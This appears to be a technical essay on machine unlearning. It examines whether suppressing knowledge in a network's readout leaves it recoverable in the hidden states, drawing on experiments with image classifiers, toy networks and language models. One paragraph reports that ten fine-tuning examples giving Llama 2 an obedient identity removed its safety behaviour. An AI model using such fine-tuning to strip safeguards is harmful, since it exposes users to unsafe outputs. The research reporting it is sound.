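The bound for the hidden state comes from treating the position along v as a signal with added noise. For the output bound, if two values of the concept lie a distance d apart along v, each logit differs between them by at most ε·d, apart from a shift common to all logits. The KL divergence between the resulting output distributions is then at most ½ε²d², and averaging over pairs of values gives the bound. Only ε depends on the readout, so a developer could reduce it to zero by changing W alone, without changing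 the information in the hidden state.

As stated, though, the two bounds aren't comparable. The output bound conditions on C, and in a transformer the context determines the hidden state exactly. Once C is given, the sampled token can't add any information about S, so I(S; Z | C) is zero whatever the readout does, even for a model that answers every question correctly. The theorem also assumes noise that is independent of the context and the concept together, but a hidden state computed from the context can't have such noise.

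Both problems disappear if we drop C and require only that the noise, along v and in every other direction, be independent of S. The same steps then give I(S; Z) ≤ ε²·Var(μ_S), which can fairly be compared with I(S; h). This version still assumes that all the information about S in the hidden state lies along v. If the concept also affects the hidden state in another direction that the readout is sensitive to, some information about it will reach the output.

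The formula for the hidden state is also limited to concepts that vary continuously. For a discrete concept, such as a year or a name, the entropy power is zero, so the formula gives no guarantee even when recovery would be easy. For example, if two possible answers sit at +3 and −3 along v and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the sign alone identifies the right answer 99.9% of the time.

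With those repairs, the theorem shows that a readout can hide information that the body retains. It doesn't establish whether any unlearning method works this way. Reisizadeh and colleagues recover forgotten answers from the hidden states of language models, but they don't report ε for the readouts, and suppression doesn't require a small ε. In the three-class example, moving one unit along μ₃ changes the logits by −0.35, −0.35 and −0.8, so ε is 0.225. The readout is still fairly sensitive to the forgotten class's direction, and movement along it lowers that class's score the most.

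### How much room real readouts leave

A trained language model may not have any insensitive directions. The readout of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and a matrix of that shape can easily pass on every direction of its input. Researchers look for insensitive directions by sorting all directions by singular value, which measures how strongly the readout matrix W amplifies each one. The singular value of a direction is an upper limit on its ε.

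Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's readout matrix drop to almost nothing for about the last dozen directions, so the readout nearly ignores them. Some neurons in the final layer write almost exclusively to these directions but still affect the output indirectly. The model rescales the hidden state to a standard size before the readout, so adding a large amount along one of these directions shrinks everything else. This makes the model less confident but barely changes the ranking of the tokens. Information stored in these directions would therefore barely affect the model's choice of words, though it might affect its probabilities.

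Xu (2026) reports in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* that a wider band of weakly amplified directions hides information much less well. Xu examined the 5% of directions that the readout amplifies least in each of ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters. On 1,024 passages of web text, Xu replaced this part of the final hidden state with its average and compared the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. The logits moved less, as expected, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average, and so did the loss. Most tokens in the vocabulary hardly differ along these directions, but the few most plausible next tokens do. When "cup" and "glass" are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the gap between their logits determines which one ranks first.

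This doesn't contradict the theorem, since ε depends on the most affected tokens, not on an average over the vocabulary. But it suggests that far fewer than 5% of directions would qualify as insensitive. Most of the extra loss came from a tenth of the passages, and the typical passage showed little, so information along a weakly amplified direction might be hidden in one context and visible in another.

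These directions carry information that the model uses before the readout. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, scrambled the least amplified 5% of directions (205 of 4,096) in four consecutive layers of two models. They gave the models passages that contradicted well-known facts and measured how often each model favoured the passage's answer. In Qwen3-8B, that rate fell from 0.88 to 0.22, while accuracy on simple questions about cities, asked without a passage, fell only from 1.00 to 0.99. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell less, from 0.83 to 0.65, and accuracy on the city questions didn't change. Scrambling an equally damaging set of other directions had much less effect on the use of passages in both models.

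So later layers can use information carried in directions that have little effect on the readout. In these tests, that information was the content of the passage, whereas unlearning usually targets facts stored in the weights. The models in all three studies had not undergone unlearning. It remains to be measured whether unlearning moves forgotten facts into such directions, or makes the readout insensitive to directions that previously affected it.

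### A network small enough to trace

Both proofs take the body as given, so neither covers training that can change it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) examines this case in a network where every feature can be tracked. The input is a list of 16 numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) 90% of the time and otherwise has a strength between 0.2 and 1. The encoder, which serves as the body, multiplies the list by a matrix to get a hidden state of four numbers. The readout then estimates all 16 features from the hidden state. Each output is a weighted sum of the four numbers plus a bias, and a ReLU sets negative results to zero.

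Samanta and colleagues represented sixteen features in four dimensions, so the features had to overlap. In the main design, they placed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions. They trained the network to reconstruct its input, then added a penalty on B's output while still training the other outputs to be accurate. They ran the main design with 100 random seeds, as part of a sweep of 1,500 networks over 15 angles between A and B. They used another 30 seeds to compare different kinds of training from the same starting point.

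Because A and B share a direction, deleting B's direction from the hidden state raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Suppressing B in the readout left A's error unchanged.

Samanta and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher B score than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance. Suppression with the encoder frozen reduced the AUROC to 0.505. Restoring a single number, B's bias, to a value saved before suppression raised it to 0.815. In the 30-seed group, the same repair raised the AUROC from 0.504 to 0.820, compared with 0.853 before suppression.

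Training had made the bias so negative that the ReLU set almost every B score to zero. Before the ReLU, the presence of B still raised the score in all 100 networks. The recovery was only partial. At a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the repaired output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. The recovery also depended on the encoder. In 30 networks that had learned their own encoders, restoring the bias raised the AUROC from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression.

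The jump from chance to 0.815 probably has no close counterpart in language models, because a softmax doesn't cut anything to zero. Lowering one token's bias makes that token less probable on every input but leaves the inputs in the same order, so the AUROC wouldn't fall. Samanta and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the ReLU with GELU, a smooth function. Suppression shrank B's output to about a twentieth of its size, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851.

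### Testing on inputs where the target is absent

Samanta and colleagues also tried repairing the model by replacing B's clipped score with its absolute value. On inputs that contain B, this did about as well as restoring the bias, with a mean squared error of 0.229 against 0.223. On inputs without B, it did much worse, with an error of 0.912 against 0.0014.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the bias is −1, B adds 0.3 to the score, and A, which points the opposite way, subtracts 0.3. An input with only B then scores −0.7, an input with only A scores −1.3, and an empty input scores −1. Taking absolute values makes the supposed B detector respond most strongly to A and least strongly to B. In all 100 networks, the patched output ranked every A-only input above every B-only input.

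The same patch would have worked in the three-class example. An image of class 3 would score 0.8 for its own class and −0.35 for the others, and an image of class 1 would still score highest for class 1. Unlearning had reversed the row in that example, whereas in the toy network the row still responded to B in the right direction.

A recovery test needs inputs for which the forgotten answer would be wrong. If a new readout outputs "Hermione" in reply to questions about Harry Potter, the researcher should also ask about characters in other books to check whether it now gives that answer everywhere. A higher probability for the forgotten token is weak evidence of recovery on its own. Samanta and colleagues trained a small transformer with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, suppressed one token by changing only the readout, and then raised that token's bias. Its mean probability over 15 runs rose from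 0.0031 to 0.0035. But raising a token's bias necessarily raises its probability on every input, and they don't count this result as recovery.

### When the body can change too

Samanta and colleagues warn that their frozen-encoder result doesn't show that networks learn to preserve what they suppress, since freezing the encoder preserves the hidden state by construction. The same caution applies to Gao and colleagues' proposition, which assumes that the class averages don't move.

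So they repeated the suppression in the 30-seed group with the encoder free to learn at the same rate as the readout. Restoring B's bias now gave only chance performance (AUROC 0.501), and a linear probe of the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. The vector that B contributes to the hidden state had shrunk in length from 0.2 to 0.0023. The result depended heavily on how fast the encoder learned. At a hundredth of the readout's learning rate, the probe still reached 0.806, but at a tenth it reached only 0.528. Recovery was also poor when only part of the body was trainable. With the encoder frozen and a trainable layer between it and the readout, restoring the bias gave only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression.

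Most of the shrinkage in B's vector came from training the other outputs. Samanta and colleagues first suppressed B with the encoder frozen, then unfroze the encoder and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's vector shrank to a length of 0.0025. When they trained on B's output alone, it shrank only to 0.176. B is independent of the other features in this design, so its contribution to the crowded hidden state is noise for the outputs that reconstruct those features, and training reduces that noise.

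If the same thing happens in larger models, ordinary training on retained data could gradually remove knowledge that unlearning had only hidden. This would fit Luo and colleagues' finding that a model stopped writing French long before its hidden states began to lose the language. But I expect the pressure to remove such knowledge to be weaker in a language model, because it has thousands of dimensions and many facts help it predict other text. The explanation for the toy network relies on B being useless for every other output.

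Even in the toy network, some information about B survived. Gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible kind of probe, detected it with an AUROC of 0.722 after the encoder had adapted, down from 0.931 before suppression. With chance as the reference, r is about 0.03 for the linear probe and about 0.5 for the trees. However, the remaining information was fragile. When Samanta and colleagues added noise equal to 10% of the hidden state's usual size, the trees' AUROC fell to 0.502, whereas before suppression the same noise had lowered it only to 0.915.

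## Earlier uses in transfer and continual learning

Researchers in other fields were retraining the readout of a frozen network to find out what the rest of the network had learned or lost before anyone used this method on unlearning. The results overturned several conclusions that they had drawn from outputs alone. In one case, the method also led them to a new mistake, which was later corrected using a reference model.

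### Learning a new task from a few examples

In few-shot learning, a network has to learn a new classification task from a few labelled examples. A task from the benchmark MiniImageNet typically has five classes, with one or five labelled pictures of each. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method from 2017, prepares a network for such tasks with two loops. The inner loop takes a few gradient steps on one task's examples, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the network does better after those steps. MAML might work because its starting weights let the whole network change quickly, or because the layers before the readout already compute features that suit new tasks, so that only the readout has to change.

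In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) trained networks with MAML as usual, then froze the body and adapted only the readout to each new task. Freezing the body lowered accuracy only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one picture per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. If accuracy before adaptation is 20%, the share of the change that a new readout reproduces, s, is 0.98 and 0.95 respectively. The readout has to change somewhat between tasks, because the same output might stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next.

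They then left the body out of the inner loop during training as well, a version they called ANIL ("almost no inner loop"). It scored 46.7% and 61.5% on MiniImageNet. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, it scored 96.2% to MAML's 93.7% with one example of each of 20 characters. They also tried discarding the readout and classifying each picture by how closely its hidden state resembled those of the labelled examples, which gave 48.0% and 62.2% on MiniImageNet. A body with random weights scored only 32.9% and 43.2% in that test. So the body had learned a great deal in the outer loop, and the finding applies only to the last few gradient steps.

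In *BOIL* (2020), Oh, Yoo and colleagues did the reverse, freezing the readout in the inner loop and adapting only the body. With five pictures per class, this scored 66.5% on MiniImageNet, against 61.8% for MAML and 63.0% for ANIL in their own runs. The gap was much larger on photographs of car models, where BOIL scored 75.2%, MAML 53.2% and ANIL 62.0%. They acknowledge that their settings suited BOIL better than the other methods.

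The two results are compatible because how much a readout can do depends on how earlier training prepared the body, and the outer loop had prepared it differently in each method. Oh and colleagues tested the bodies without a readout, assigning each picture to the class whose average hidden state was nearest. MAML's body scored 64.6% before adapting to the new task and 64.5% afterwards, while BOIL's went from 32.0% to 64.6%. A readout-only baseline would therefore give a high s for MAML and probably a low one for BOIL, although both methods solve the same tasks.

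The choice of benchmark may also matter. Raghu and colleagues had warned that they mainly studied standard datasets, and *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) set out to build a benchmark on which MAML would reuse its features less.

### Birds and backgrounds

Waterbirds is a set of artificial pictures in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures break this pattern. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was only 74.9%. One natural explanation for this gap is that the network had learned to recognise water instead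 of birds.

They then discarded the readout and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers of all four combinations. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up 1% of the data. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The table compares these results with Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network with extra weight on whichever group it handles worst. The last two rows are text tasks, judging whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI) and spotting toxic comments (CivilComments).

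| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | New readout | Whole network (Group DRO) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 1.09 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 0.99 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 0.75 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 1.01 |

These values of s are approximate because the new readouts trained on balanced validation data that Group DRO used only for tuning. With the new readouts, average accuracy fell by about four points on both picture tasks.

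Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the networks on birds against a plain grey background. One network, trained without any mismatched pictures, scored 38.4% on the worst combination in the ordinary test. On grey backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey-background pictures. But all these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, so they may have learned about birds there.

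To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on mismatched pictures. But when the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing, a new linear classifier could still identify it well from the hidden states.

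Later papers reported that, surprisingly, a new readout helps even when its training data are as unbalanced as the original data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the explanation was neural collapse, the clustering of hidden states around class averages that Gao and colleagues' proof assumes. They saw no strong sign of it on four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. They traced the benefit to balance instead, because a new readout beat the original network only when its training data were better balanced than the network's had been. The new readout's worst-group accuracy closely tracked that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance.

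The score after retraining therefore depends heavily on the new readout's training data, as Dolgova and colleagues also found when they left out the forgotten classes. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) retrained the last layer on balanced medical data and found that this can help the worst group but still leaves the classifier susceptible to misleading features.

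### What remains of an old task

Continual learning trains a network on one task after another, usually without going back to earlier data. Accuracy on the old tasks tends to collapse, which researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, argued that this drop in accuracy can overstate how much the network has forgotten. If later training only reordered the entries of the hidden state, the old readout would fail completely even though no information had been lost.

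Davari and colleagues therefore trained a new readout on the old task's data before and after the network learned other tasks. In a two-task version of CIFAR-10, learning the second task lowered accuracy on the first from 85% to 64%, but accuracy with a new readout fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. With ten tasks from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the first task dropped from 82.2% to 20.8% after the last task, and a new readout raised it to 64.8%. Making the network four times wider barely affected the ordinary score (21.2%) but raised the score with a new readout to 70.5%, so the test also changed a conclusion about network size. They concluded that the hidden states lose little that matters for the old tasks.

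Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, objected that a new readout can do fairly well on a task before the network has ever trained on it, using features from other tasks. They proposed measuring forgetting relative to what the network gained:

relative forgetting = (just after the task − later) / (just after the task − just before it),

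where each term is the accuracy of a new readout. On a sequence of 19 tasks from MiniImageNet, this came out close to 1 for all but the first few tasks. Nearly everything the body had gained from a task was gone after a few more.

For each early task they tested, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence without that task. This second network is a reference model, though they didn't call it one. Immediately after training on a task, the first network scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher on it than the second. By the end of the sequence, the difference was between 0.1 and 2.3 points on each of the nine tasks tested, too small to distinguish clearly from zero. Most of the apparent memory of the early tasks was knowledge that the later tasks also taught. In the recovery test's terms, r was close to zero.

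The distinction matters a great deal for a claim about what remains of a particular piece of training, but not to a developer who only wants to recover an old skill with little retraining, since the new readout works either way. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated part of the experiment on CIFAR-100, and the new readout's accuracy again fell quickly to its level before the task. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) accepts that a successful probe doesn't straightforwardly show that knowledge of a task remains, and combines probing with other tests.

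### Lost facts that return

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, asked the same question about facts in a language model. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained a model from random weights on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions about the same 100,000. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had not seen, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps.

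To check whether the model had lost the facts, they fine-tuned it on half of the old questions for one epoch and tested it on the other half. The two halves shared no facts, as in Deeb and Roger's design. Accuracy on the held-out half was nearly 100% during those first 150 steps and 96% at the end of the new task. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model had kept the facts but lost "task alignment", the ability to apply them to the task.

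In their safety example, ten training examples that gave Llama 2 7B Chat a new, fully obedient identity cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies because refusing is a single habit, and ten examples might teach it to a model that had never had it. They did not test this by giving the same ten refusals to a model without safety training.

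In both cases the recovery step fine-tuned the model, not just its readout, and the disruption seems to start far from the readout. Zheng and colleagues compared the weight changes layer by layer and traced the disruption to the bottom layers, including the input embeddings. Freezing the bottom layers while the model learned about the new people raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. In the safety example, freezing six bottom layers during the harmful fine-tuning kept the jailbreak rate at 1.2%, compared with 99.8% without freezing. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) instead locates the problem between the hidden states and the output layer, and proposes that fine-tuning the output layers alone can repair it.

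Both accounts could be right if a change that begins in the network's lower layers reaches the last hidden state in a simple form. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They pretrained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then trained it on new people whose answers overlapped only with B's. Recall of A collapsed, partly returned while training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined.

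They reproduced this in a two-layer network where each fact has an input vector, or key,

k_i = √α·μ + √(1 − α)·e_i.

All facts share μ, while e_i is specific to fact i. Because μ is shared, each step on the new facts pushes the hidden states of all the old facts in nearly the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. Leaving normalisation aside, adding one vector v to every hidden state adds the same W·v to every set of logits, just as a change in the constants b would. The shift favours the part of the vocabulary that contains the new answers, so tokens there outrank A's answers. Even at the lowest point, the correct answer ranked first among the answers in A's half of the vocabulary for most of A's facts. A new readout should be able to undo much of this damage, although the body caused it.

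Normalisation, the rescaling before the readout, explains why recall returns without any old data. When there is a large common shift, normalisation shrinks the part that identifies each fact. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, and further training shrinks it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow, lasting decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift in their transformer, the collapse disappeared.

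### Where a new readout fell short

In the cases where a new readout succeeded, the body already computed features that the old readout used badly or not at all. Those features had been useful in earlier training, since few-shot test tasks resemble the training tasks and a bird's shape helps to classify ImageNet photographs. When the features had not been useful in earlier training, a new readout did much worse. Kirichenko and colleagues used two-part pictures with an easy digit in the top half. When the digit had always given the right answer and the bottom half showed a car or a truck, a new classifier could no longer identify the bottom half well. Adapting only the readout also did poorly when the training and test subjects were very different. When Oh and colleagues trained a larger network on cars and tested it on MiniImageNet, ANIL scored 35.0% and BOIL 45.9%.

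Retraining only the readout fails most clearly at changing a network's reliance on texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture, while people rely on shape. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Training a whole network on Stylized ImageNet, a version of the photographs without the original textures, raised this to 81.4%. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained only a new readout on the same pictures, it reached 34.0%, so s was 0.21. The new readout kept more accuracy on ordinary photographs (65.1%, against 60.3% for the whole network), but most of the shift from texture to shape required changing the body.

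## Experiments on image classifiers made to forget a class

Researchers have run both the readout-only baseline and the recovery test most fully on image classifiers. A classifier gives one label per picture, so the tests don't have to account for generated text, and the networks are small enough to train a reference model from scratch. Training a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, takes about two and a half hours.

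### Head distillation

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues built what amounts to a readout-only baseline, which they called head distillation, in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (first posted May 2024). They froze the body of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained only the readout to match the original model's output probabilities, computed with the logit of the class to be forgotten set to minus infinity. This target gives that class a probability of zero and keeps the other nine in their original proportions.

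Head distillation took 6.2 seconds to train, roughly 30 to 60 times less than the five unlearning methods in the comparison. Like all of them, it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, and its test accuracy was comparable to theirs. In the membership inference test, a second classifier is trained to distinguish training pictures from unseen ones by how spread out the model's output probabilities are, and is then applied to the forgotten pictures. It classified 10.6% of them as training data when they went through the reference model, against 91.5% for the original model. Head distillation came closest of the six methods to the reference model's result. It came second when Jeon and colleagues measured how far each model's output probabilities were from the reference model's.

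Changing a single number, the forgotten class's constant in b, should do about as well on all these tests as retraining the whole readout, because making that constant very negative would match the target arbitrarily closely.

### New readouts on unlearned bodies

Jeon and colleagues also gave each frozen body a readout with random weights and trained it on 2% of the training set, about 1,000 pictures, of which roughly 100 showed the forgotten class. On the reference model's body, the new readout recognised at most 41% of the forgotten class's test pictures. It recognised over 82% on bodies unlearned with random labels, SalUn or Bad Teacher. SalUn also uses random labels but changes only the weights that matter most for the forgotten class, while Bad Teacher distils from an incompetent network on that class. If a new readout on the original body would recognise about 95%, in line with the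 original model's ordinary test accuracy, r is at least 0.76 for these three methods.

Since a new readout tests only the last hidden state, Jeon and colleagues proposed a measure that covers several layers. For each layer ℓ, let I_ℓ be the mutual information between the hidden state and a yes-or-no label for whether the picture belongs to the forgotten class. The Information Difference Index is

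IDI = Σ_ℓ [I_ℓ(unlearned) − I_ℓ(reference)] / Σ_ℓ [I_ℓ(original) − I_ℓ(reference)].

This measure is r with mutual information in place of accuracy. I_ℓ is estimated by freezing the network up to layer ℓ, giving the later layers random weights and training them to predict the label. On CIFAR-10, SalUn scored 0.936 and the random-labels method scored 0.830. SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on retained classes and disagree on the forgotten one, scored −0.056. Head distillation scores exactly 1 because it keeps all of the original model's layers below the head.

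Jeon and colleagues also tried other models in place of the reference. The ranking of methods stayed the same, because a new reference shifts and rescales every method's score in the same way. But the scores themselves changed, with gradient ascent, for example, going from 0.334 to 0.506. So a developer without a proper reference can learn which of two methods leaves more behind, but not whether either leaves more than it should. The same is true of r, provided the original model scores higher than the reference.

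A low index can also result from damage to the network. A network with random weights scored −1.281. On ImageNet, retraining the last ten layers from scratch gave −0.051, which looks like nearly perfect unlearning, but test accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 75.9% for the reference.

### Ordinary unlearning with the body frozen

Head distillation was designed to do well on output scores. Gao and colleagues instead tested seven existing methods, running each once on the whole network and once on the readout alone. They used ResNet-18 and repeated every experiment with five to ten choices of what to forget. Three of the methods were random labels, SalUn and SCRUB. The other four were fine-tuning on retained classes only; NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forgotten class with ordinary training on the rest; UNSIR, which trains on noise designed to disrupt the class and then repairs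 the model; and SVD, which suppresses the directions that distinguish the forgotten class, without any training. Before unlearning, accuracy on the classes to be forgotten was about 94% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100.

| Accuracy on forgotten classes (%), whole network / readout only | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 47.7 / 0.0 | 52.5 / 0.0 | 53.2 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 0.0 |
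| NegGrad+ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Random labels | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 2.3 |
| SalUn | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 4.2 |
| SVD | 0.0 / 0.0 | 57.4 / 68.5 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 55.6 / 50.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 5.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.4 | 3.8 / 0.0 | 14.6 / 0.5 |

In 27 of these 28 comparisons, s is at least 0.93. The exception is SVD with three classes, where s is 0.70, but neither version forgot much in that case. SCRUB's 5.0% on CIFAR-100 has a standard deviation of 9.0 across the five classes tried, which suggests that one or two classes account for most of it. Fine-tuning worked better on the readout alone. When the whole network was trainable, the model still recognised about half or more of the pictures it was meant to forget.

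The readout-only versions did little harm to the other classes. Their retained accuracy matched or exceeded that of the full versions in 21 of the 28 comparisons. The largest shortfall was for NegGrad+ with ten classes, where the readout-only version scored 66.9% and the full version 70.8%.

So zero accuracy on a forgotten class is no evidence that the body changed. Gao and colleagues examined the body directly during one run, in which they used random labels to make a CIFAR-10 model forget aeroplanes. Output accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while the accuracy of a linear probe on the hidden states hardly changed throughout.

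### What a model that never saw the class can learn

For their main recovery test, Gao and colleagues trained a new linear readout on the full training set, including the forgotten class. When one CIFAR-10 class had been forgotten, the new readout recognised 92.5% of that class's test images on the body unlearned with random labels and 92.6% on the body unlearned with SalUn, compared with 94.0% on the original body. On their own, these figures suggest that unlearning left the body's information about the class almost intact.

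But the new readout also reached 77.4% on the reference body, which had never trained on any pictures of the class. Most of the recovery on any unlearned body could therefore have happened without any memory of the class. SCRUB's 74.8% is slightly below the reference's score.

The next table gives r for the tasks where the original body scored well above the reference. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, and Gao and colleagues used the larger ResNet-50 for it. The values are approximate because they come from averages over the different choices of class.

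| | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New readout on original body (%) | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| New readout on reference body (%) | 77.4 | 67.3 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| r, fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| r, random labels | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| r, SalUn | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| r, UNSIR | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
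| r, SCRUB | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| r, NegGrad+ | −0.62 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| r, SVD | −0.93 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Random labels and SalUn suppress the class on every task. When NegGrad+ is used to forget one CIFAR-10 class, s is 1 but r is negative, because training left the body worse at this class than a body never trained on it. The same method has an r of 0.68 on Tiny-ImageNet. SCRUB's results vary as much. On a single CIFAR-10 class, its r and IDI are both close to zero, though the two values come from different groups, which trained their own models and used different tests. Jeon and colleagues measured an IDI for SCRUB of 0.517 on ImageNet and 0.907 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. A claim that SCRUB erases or suppresses a class therefore needs to name the network and the task.

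When a single class is forgotten on CIFAR-100, r is no longer meaningful because its denominator is negative. The new readout recognised 85.2% of the forgotten class on the reference body and 75.0% on the original. The two bodies with the lowest scores, NegGrad+'s and SVD's, would therefore get the highest r, nearly 1.8.

This odd result probably arises because a network fits its own training pictures more tightly than new ones. The reference body was not trained on the forgotten class, so the hidden states of that class's training pictures spread out about as widely as those of its test pictures. The new readout therefore assigns the class a large region, which also includes some pictures of other classes. Accuracy on the retained classes did fall when the reference got its new readout, from 76.0% to 74.1%, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 94.7% to 90.5%. Chance may also have contributed, since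 the experiment used only five classes with 100 test pictures each.

### Why 2% of the data gives a different reference score

On CIFAR-10, the reference scored at most 41% in one study and 77% in the other, probably mainly because the studies trained the new readout on different amounts of data. One used 2% of CIFAR-10, which contains about 100 pictures of the forgotten class, and the other used the full set, which contains 5,000. The two groups also trained their own networks, and Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten classes.

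In the original model, the hidden states of a class form a compact cluster, and 100 examples are enough to locate it. In the reference model, Jeon and colleagues found the forgotten class scattered among the clusters of several other classes. A linear readout can still separate it by combining many small differences across the 512 entries of the hidden state, but it needs far more examples to learn which differences are reliable. More data therefore raises the reference model's score a lot but barely changes the original's.

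Gao and colleagues also ran a test that has no weights to train, so it can learn much less from the same data. It assigns each picture to the class with the nearest average hidden state. With one CIFAR-10 class forgotten, the reference scored 47.1% and the original 94.0%, a gap almost three times as wide as with the trained readout. On this test, r is 0.99 for SalUn, 0.71 for random labels and 0.18 for SCRUB. The ranking of these three hardly changes, but r for random labels was 0.91 with the trained readout, so neither value can be treated as the definitive share of the class that remains.

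The low-data test is the relevant one for a claim that the class would be hard to restore. The full-data test suits a claim that the hidden states contain no more information about the class than the reference model's do, though it makes a difference harder to detect. Neither study reports results across the full range between the two amounts of data.

### When the reference has seen similar pictures

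Larger networks usually start from weights pretrained on a large, general image collection, and this can ruin the comparison. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and made their reference by fine-tuning the same pretrained network without one class. A new readout recognised 97.7% of the missing class on the reference body and 98.2% on the original. These results differ by only half a point, so r has no useful meaning. The reference had never trained on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes or birds, but its pretraining included many photographs of both.

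Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, ran into the same problem with a different recovery method. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and made it forget birds. With a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features, they picked out 20 features specific to birds. Removing these from the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and barely affected the other classes. They then ran each bird picture through both the original and the unlearned model and changed each of these features in a middle layer of the unlearned one to

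u + 10·(o − u),

where u is the feature's value in the unlearned model and o its value in the original. Of eleven approximate unlearning methods, seven recovered to more than 80% on birds in at least one of three layers, and three of them reached 100%. But the model retrained without birds recovered to between 95.7% and 99.6%. Jang and colleagues conclude that features from pretraining survive retraining.

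That may be so, but the method also adds information. A factor of 1 would copy the original model's value, and a factor of 10 far exceeds it. The values also come from a model that still recognises birds, so the later layers of the unlearned model only have to turn a strong supplied signal into the right label. High restoration therefore shows that those layers still respond to the features, but it is much weaker evidence that the unlearned model computes them itself.

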